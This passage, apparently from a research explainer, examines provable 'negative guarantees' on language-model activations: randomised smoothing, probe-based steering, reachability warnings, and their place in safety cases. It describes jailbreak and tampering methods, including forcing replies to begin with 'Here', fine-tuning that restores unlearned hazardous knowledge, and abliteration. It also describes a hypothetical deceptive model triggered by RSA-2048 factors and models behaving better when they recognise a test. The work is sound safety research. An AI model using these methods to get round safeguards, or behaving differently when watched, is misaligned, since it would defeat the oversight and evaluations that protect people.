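Randomised smoothing turns random samples into a guarantee about every intervention up to a given size, at the cost of changing the model. The developer adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, to the activations where the intervention acts. Let $q$ be the probability of a forbidden response with noise but no intervention. For any intervention $v$ chosen without knowledge of the noise, the probability is then at most

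$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The intervention only shifts the centre of the noise. Of all regions that the noise lands in with probability $q$, the tail of the bell curve furthest in the direction of $v$ gains the most probability from the shift. The formula gives that tail's probability after the shift, so the bound holds however complicated the network is, and for whole responses as well as single tokens.

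The developer can't calculate $q$ exactly but can limit it with the Clopper–Pearson formula. The table uses 99% confidence.

| Length of the intervention | Limit after 1,000 clean noisy runs | Limit after 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53% | 0.0001% |
| $\sigma$ | 6.0% | 0.009% |
| $2\sigma$ | 29% | 0.30% |
| $3\sigma$ | 67% | 4.0% |

The 1% chance of error comes only from estimating $q$. If that estimate is valid, the limit holds for all interventions of the stated length at once, including the worst one.

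The difficulty is the amount of noise required. At width 4,096, the noise has length about $64\sigma$. The steering vector that Shih and colleagues used in Llama-3.1-8B had length 20.2. Covering that vector with a radius of $2\sigma$ requires $\sigma\approx10$, which makes the noise about 32 times as long as the vector. The model would have to remain useful with that much noise. If the intervention adds a vector at each of 1,000 positions and the noise is independent at each, the combined length of the intervention grows by a factor of about 32.

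A developer who knows the direction can avoid both problems by randomising only the coefficient and drawing it once for the whole response. The formula then uses the change in the coefficient instead of $\lVert v\rVert$, and neither the width nor the number of positions matters.

In every version, the guarantee applies to the noisy model, not the plain one. Suppose the plain model gives a forbidden answer only when its activation is within 0.001 of the original $h$. Adding noise almost never leaves the activation that close to $h$, so the noisy model passes with excellent limits, even though the plain model gives the forbidden answer without any intervention. The developer therefore has to deploy the noise along with the model.

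### Keeping activations on one side of a probe

Some methods instead try to keep the activations out of a region that leads to harmful text. In Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, a linear probe marks that region. A probe is a small classifier that reads one layer's activations, and the researchers trained one per layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Their method, LiSeCo, checks each layer as the model writes. If the probe's toxicity score for the activation $x$ exceeds a threshold $p$, LiSeCo adds

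$$\theta=\frac{\log(1/p-1)-w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction from toxic to harmless.

The probe's score is $1/(1+e^{w\cdot x})$, so it is at most $p$ when $w\cdot x$ is at least $\log(1/p-1)$. The activations that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, and $\theta$ is the shortest step to that boundary. For example, if $w\cdot x=-1$, the score is 73%. Lowering it to 10% requires raising $w\cdot x$ to about 2.2, which takes a step of length about 1.6 if $w$ has length 2.

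The theorem proves that the corrected activation's score never exceeds $p$. Since the correction depends only on the activation it receives, this bound holds after an intervention of any size, provided LiSeCo runs afterwards and no one tampers with it.

Extending the guarantee from activations to text requires assumptions. Cheng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "in probability", but $p$ is a probe score, not a measured frequency of toxic text. The method assumes that toxicity corresponds to a region on one side of a flat boundary at each layer, and that the probe identifies this region correctly. The probes averaged 86% to 90% accuracy on held-out comments. Cheng and colleagues measured that accuracy on ordinary activations, whereas LiSeCo moves activations to the boundary and leaves every direction perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. If later layers also compute toxicity from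 one of those directions, the text can stay toxic.

The researchers tested LiSeCo on prompts that the unmodified models had continued with toxic text: 25 for Llama-3-8B and 37 each for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A separate classifier scored the new continuations for toxicity. Lowering the threshold $p$ produced fewer toxic continuations, and at $p=0.01$ Llama did about as well as its instruction-tuned version. But $p$ capped the share of toxic continuations only for Mistral. The probes' scores also correlated most strongly with the classifier's for Mistral (0.38), compared with 0.20 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 for Pythia.

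### Learning which activations lead to harm

A probe of this kind evaluates the current activation. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, which is meant to predict whether the response will become harmful later. BRT-Align adapts backward reachability, a robotics method that starts from a set of failure states and finds which earlier states lead to them.

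At each token, an existing classifier of offensive language scores the text so far. Let $\ell$ be 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, so that $\ell\le0$ counts as a failure. The value of a state $z_t$ is the lowest $\ell$ from that point to the end, which one can compute backwards:

$$V(z_t)=\min\big(\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\big).$$

If $\ell$ over five tokens is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, then $V$ is −0.2 for the first four tokens and 0.2 for the last. $V$ is therefore negative from the first token, three tokens before the offensive one appears.

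If $V$ were exact, a positive value would prove that the classifier never flags the rest of the response. But Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network to predict $V$ from sample responses, and they do not prove a bound on its error. They also treat the layer 20 activation at the latest token as the full state. A transformer also attends to earlier positions, so two texts with the same layer 20 activation at the latest token can continue differently. The reachability argument is therefore exact only for a simplified model of text generation.

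It worked fairly well as a warning system. On Llama2-7b, the main version flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. Its first warning came on average between tokens 7 and 12, depending on the model.

When the predicted value is too low, BRT-Align also steers by sampling changes to the activation within a chosen radius and adding the one with the highest predicted value. The table covers only prompts that led to offensive responses without steering.

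| Model | Responses that were inoffensive after steering |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% |

For each model, this was higher than with either of the two earlier methods Karnik and Bansal tested. But 15% to 46% of the responses were still offensive, according to the same classifier that provided the training labels. The changes were also large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest layer 20 activation had length 80. Picking the change with the highest predicted value also tends to select one whose value was overestimated.

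A learned $V$ could still help with a proof, because checking a proposed boundary can be easier than finding one. A verifier would have to show that every state with a positive $V$ has a positive $\ell$ and leads to another state with a positive $V$. Any response that starts from such a state would then stay inoffensive at every step, however $V$ was trained. But the state would have to include the stored activations at all earlier positions, and the verifier would have to bound the whole language model and the classifier over a very large region.

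## What safety claims could a negative guarantee support?

A developer may use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, to justify releasing a model. A negative guarantee could be one step in that argument. But it covers only the activations in a stated set, while a safety case has to account for customers, attackers and prompts. How much the guarantee helps depends on who controls the activations.

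### A steering vector in a deployed product

Suppose a company steers its support chatbot to be friendlier and claims that the steering never stops it from refusing dangerous requests. The company chooses the vector, the layer and the coefficient, so it knows exactly which interventions the guarantee has to cover.

Such a proof adds nothing if the coefficient is fixed, because under greedy decoding a single run shows what the model writes for a given prompt at that coefficient. The steered model is then just another model, and the open question is how it behaves on untested prompts.

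A proof becomes useful when the coefficient varies, for example because customers can set friendliness anywhere from 0 to 8. The company could take 500 dangerous requests and prove that, at every coefficient in that range, each reply starts with the same word as the unsteered refusal. If it drew the requests at random from its logs, it could also use the sampling formula from the previous section to bound how often the proof would fail for similar requests.

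The first word of a reply can strongly affect whether a model answers a harmful request. Mishra and colleagues forced chat models to begin their replies with "Here", then let them continue freely. On 572 harmful requests, this raised the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from 3.8% to 92.8%. They judged the replies by matching set phrases, so some of these answers may be useless. Proving that steering can't change the first word would rule out this route to compliance, but a model can also start with a refusal and then comply.

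### An attacker with access to the model

A more ambitious claim is that a model stays safe even when someone deliberately alters its activations. Suppose a developer proves this for every change up to length 1. A person who has downloaded the weights can still add a vector of length 2 or 100, so the proof supports the claim only against people who can't make changes larger than 1.

Such a person doesn't need to intervene on the activations. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, points to two alternatives that need little compute: LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting small added matrices, and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals. Either one produces a different network, which the certificate doesn't cover.

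Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how easily this kind of tampering succeeds in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge by prompting and by tampering. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
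|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Che and colleagues tested eight methods. Prompts recovered little from the model trained with representation rerouting, but tampering recovered nearly everything. Only Tamper Attack Resistance resisted the attacks, and it left a model that had trouble writing fluently. Fine-tuning was the most effective attack and needed at most 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

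A size limit makes sense when something enforces it. A service could let customers upload their own steering vectors and shorten any vector above the certified length before adding it. The guarantee would then depend on the security of the server that runs this check. Some changes also have a natural limit, such as the rounding error from storing activations in fewer bits. A certificate could show that this compression never changes a particular decision.

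### From activations to prompts

Most users can influence the model only through prompts, so the relevant claim for them is that no prompt elicits the behaviour. Nobody can test this directly because there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible texts of 20 tokens.

A guarantee about activations could settle the question without listing the texts. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer, at every position, when the model reads text $x$. Let $S$ now be a set of activations rather than of changes to them, and let $g$ and $U$ be the later layers and the forbidden outputs, as before. The argument has two premises:

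- Containment: $a(x)\in S$ for every text $x$ that fits in the model's context window.
- Exclusion: $g(s)\notin U$ for every $s\in S$.

It follows that $g(a(x))\notin U$ for every text $x$. This holds at every step of a long response, because the prompt and the reply so far also form a text.

Suppose the activation is a single number, texts only produce values from −2 to 2, and the later layers write the forbidden token whenever the number exceeds 3. If $S$ runs from −2.5 to 2.5, both premises hold and no prompt can produce the token. If $S$ runs from −4 to 4, containment still holds but exclusion fails, so the proof fails even though it is still true that no prompt can produce the token.

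In real models, it is hard to find a set large enough for containment and small enough for exclusion. Every layer's output is bounded, so some ball contains the activations of all texts, but it is probably so large that many points inside it produce the behaviour. A set drawn around recorded activations is smaller but only reflects a sample, and an attacker will look for prompts whose activations fall outside it. Even ordinary toxic prompts mostly fell outside the box that Kezins and colleagues drew for their Llama classifier.

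The developer could instead guarantee containment by adding a step that moves any activation outside $S$ to the nearest point inside it. Containment then holds for every text and for any intervention at an earlier layer, but the model may behave differently on unusual texts. Exclusion still needs a proof that covers every token position at once.

The forbidden behaviour also needs a more careful definition than a single token. Bhargava and colleagues added prompts of at most ten tokens to Wikipedia passages and could make three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters produce the actual next token at least 97% of the time. Adding at most four tokens made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. A claim that no prompt can make a general-purpose model write a particular token is therefore usually false, and a low initial probability is not evidence for it.

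A realistic claim would depend on the text as well as the output, for example that an assistant never transfers money unless the user has confirmed the payment. Containment then only has to hold for texts without a confirmation. But $S$ also has to leave out the activations of texts with a confirmation, because a transfer is correct for those texts but would still violate exclusion.

### Relaxed adversarial training

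Relaxed adversarial training is an earlier form of the idea of covering inputs with a broader and simpler set. Paul Christiano proposed it, and *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) formalised it. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training then penalises the model for that behaviour.

Without such a search, clean tests give only weak assurance. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ independent tests, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Hubinger calculates that the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

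$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million tests with no failures, there is still about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next million uses, even if those uses resemble the tests.

Searching for bad inputs doesn't always help either. A deceptive model might behave well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. An adversary searching for bad inputs can't show the model those factors without finding them. Christiano's relaxation lets the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors", without producing one. Hubinger scores a description by multiplying the probability that a real input fits it by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input.

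A set of activations can serve the same purpose as such a description. To act on the factors, the model must compute somewhere whether the text contains them. An adversary that edits activations can set the result of that computation to "yes" without factoring anything. If $S$ contains the activations of every text, including texts with the factors, a proof of exclusion also rules out this hidden behaviour.

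Several groups now train models to withstand changes to their activations, a method called latent adversarial training. According to Che and colleagues, it can improve resistance to types of attack that the training didn't include. But the training relies on a search for harmful changes, which a negative guarantee would replace with a proof. Without that proof, the finished model may still fail at an activation the search missed.

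### Why a steering success reveals little about prompts

A drawback of the larger set is that nearly all of its points may correspond to no text. Mishra and colleagues proved in April 2026 that steered activations almost surely match no prompt's activations. Only finitely many texts fit in a context window, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points is very unlikely to produce another.

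The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Finding one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero is therefore enough to rule out the first case.

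The theorem covers ordinary steering vectors, which depend on the weights because they are differences between average activations. It also covers a vector designed to match another prompt's activations exactly at one position. The activations then almost surely differ at the next position. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but an experiment with a model stored at 4-bit precision gave similar results.

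Mishra and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts from activations in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using an algorithm that tries every token at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model still refused it.

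Researchers also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the prompt produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

So steering a model into answering a harmful request doesn't show that some prompt could do the same. For example, on a variant of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training, steering succeeded on 91% of requests, but forcing the reply to begin with "Here" never worked. The theorem doesn't show that prompts are safe either, because it only rules out a prompt producing exactly the same activations as steering. On the six models without this training, the "Here" attack succeeded on 77% to almost 100% of requests.

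The inference from impossibility is still valid, because containment only requires that every text's activations lie in $S$. Points in $S$ that no text produces can make exclusion false or harder to prove, but they can't make a valid proof wrong. In the one-number example, no prompt can reach 3.5, but steering there produces the forbidden token, so exclusion can't be proved for the larger set.

If steering makes a model produce a forbidden token, this would show that a prompt can do so too if some prompt's activations came close enough to the steered ones. If the forbidden token leads by $m$ under steering, and this lead changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then any prompt whose activations are less than $m/K$ from the steered ones also produces the token. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can come to future work.

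### Do attacks on activations predict attacks with prompts?

Models that are easy to attack through their activations might also tend to be easy to attack with prompts, even if one weakness doesn't imply the other. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology. They used five prompt attacks, two attacks on activations and four on weights. Each attack had to work across many questions, so that it recovered knowledge instead of just forcing a particular answer.

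The success of the activation attacks correlated with that of the most successful prompt attack. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted how well that prompt attack would do raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This gain is modest, and the 65 models are not independent, since most are successive checkpoints from eight training runs.

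A cautious safety case would benefit more from an attack that is always at least as strong as any prompt. Fine-tuning came close. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, on 60. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result doesn't show whether resisting activation attacks implies resisting prompts. The correlations were also weaker for the private attack, and only pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted it clearly.

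Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation. Nine models are too few to settle whether one exists, and all nine came from the same base model. The evidence therefore supports using activation attacks to find weak models, but not treating a failed activation attack as a sign that no prompt will work.

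### Should safety cases rest on proofs?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want the safety case to rest mostly on proofs. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, and that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find the weakness. Proofs may be hard to find but are easy to check, so people could accept them from an AI they don't trust. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules.

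Their plan mostly avoids certifying neural networks. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary code with proofs, because the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example: a program extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network and rewrote it in Python, and a formal verification tool then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the Python code, so it doesn't cover the network if the network stays in use.

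*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, which can include neural networks and may prove only limits on probability. A guarantee needs a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for people to read. On this scale, an automated search that uses a model's internal states is level 5, and a sound negative guarantee would be level 9. But the negative guarantee would not include a world model, so it could rule out an output without showing what harm that prevents.

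AI testing has been compared to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is also reliable only if deployment resembles the test, and that condition fails if a system can recognise when it is being tested.

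### The objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

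Dickson also doubts anyone can build the necessary world models soon. To prove a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the starting conditions is just as hard, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

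A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That specification is much more tractable, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Negative guarantees about language models involve the same trade-off when they replace "harmful advice" with a list of forbidden tokens.

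Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in part by noting that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved within it holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 37%, so long-term guarantees need very accurate models. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

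Their third answer is that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing because the AI needs only one working plan, which it can adjust along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance.

These objections are weaker against a guarantee about activations than against a claim about harm. A neural network is a mathematical object, and a verifier that can read its weights and prompt exactly doesn't need a model of physics or a brain scan. The difficulty returns when a safety case moves from claiming that the model never writes a particular command to claiming that nobody gets hurt.

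Dickson also objects that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model on the server is the one in the proof, and this objection applies here in full. To address it, a developer would have to let inspectors check the weights and the code that runs them, and recheck them as they change.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues more directly against verifying networks, citing the size of the models and the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. Verified code written to replace networks probably can't compete with them at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

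In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating how often a model behaves catastrophically, as an alternative to worst-case proof. ARC plans to build an estimator that is hard to fool and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If this works, it could cover failures too rare for sampling to find, but the result would still be an estimate rather than a guarantee.

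### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro named two very hard steps in their plan: writing code that meets a specification, and proving that it does. People had done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. AI can reduce that effort. In MetaMath, a large collection of formal mathematics, the share of theorems that AI could prove on its own rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022, and AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs. The labour required is therefore a weaker objection to verifying ordinary software than it was.

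This helps with the programs around a language model. Developers could use AI to prove that a grammar mask, a limit on steering vectors or a step that forces activations into $S$ meets its specification. They could also prove that the verifiers are correct, which would remove some of what people must currently take on trust when they rely on a certificate.

Formal verification does much less for the network itself than for ordinary software. A proof about software can follow the program's division into functions with separate purposes, but a trained network has no such divisions. If a proof fails because of a bug, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines, but if it fails because the network lacks the property, someone has to narrow the claim or retrain the model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere.

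The objections about the physical world remain as strong as before. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving, but thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification. Proving that a program never makes a memory error requires no theory of what people do with the program. Better provers also would not settle what counts as harm, although Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

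### What a certificate would add to a system card

Developers already use steering as safety evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Mishra and colleagues describe one such test by Anthropic. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. Anthropic then steered it to suppress its awareness of being tested, and unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial with a particular vector. (Mishra and colleagues name the model as Claude 4.5 but cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.)

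The test addresses a serious problem, since a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. But it covers only the vectors and coefficients the testers tried. The steered activations may also differ from those of a model that believes it is in deployment, so the true rate of unsafe behaviour could be higher or lower than 8%.

A certificate would let the testers cover a range of internal states without having to identify the right one. They might choose five vectors related to awareness of testing and 200 scenarios in which the model can delete a log file. The certificate could then guarantee that, in each scenario, no combination of these vectors with coefficients between −2 and 2 makes the delete command the model's top choice.

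The certificate covers any difference between a test and real deployment that is a combination of these vectors within the stated range, even if no tester tried that combination. Whether five vectors are enough has to be tested empirically, and the proof does not cover a 201st scenario.

The system card could report the certificate next to the results of a search. For a single vector, it might state that the delete command is provably never the top choice for coefficients up to 1.2, that a search produced the command at 3.0, and that the range in between is undecided. Developers can already supply the search result, but current verifiers cannot supply the certificate for a model of this size unless the intervention acts just before the output.
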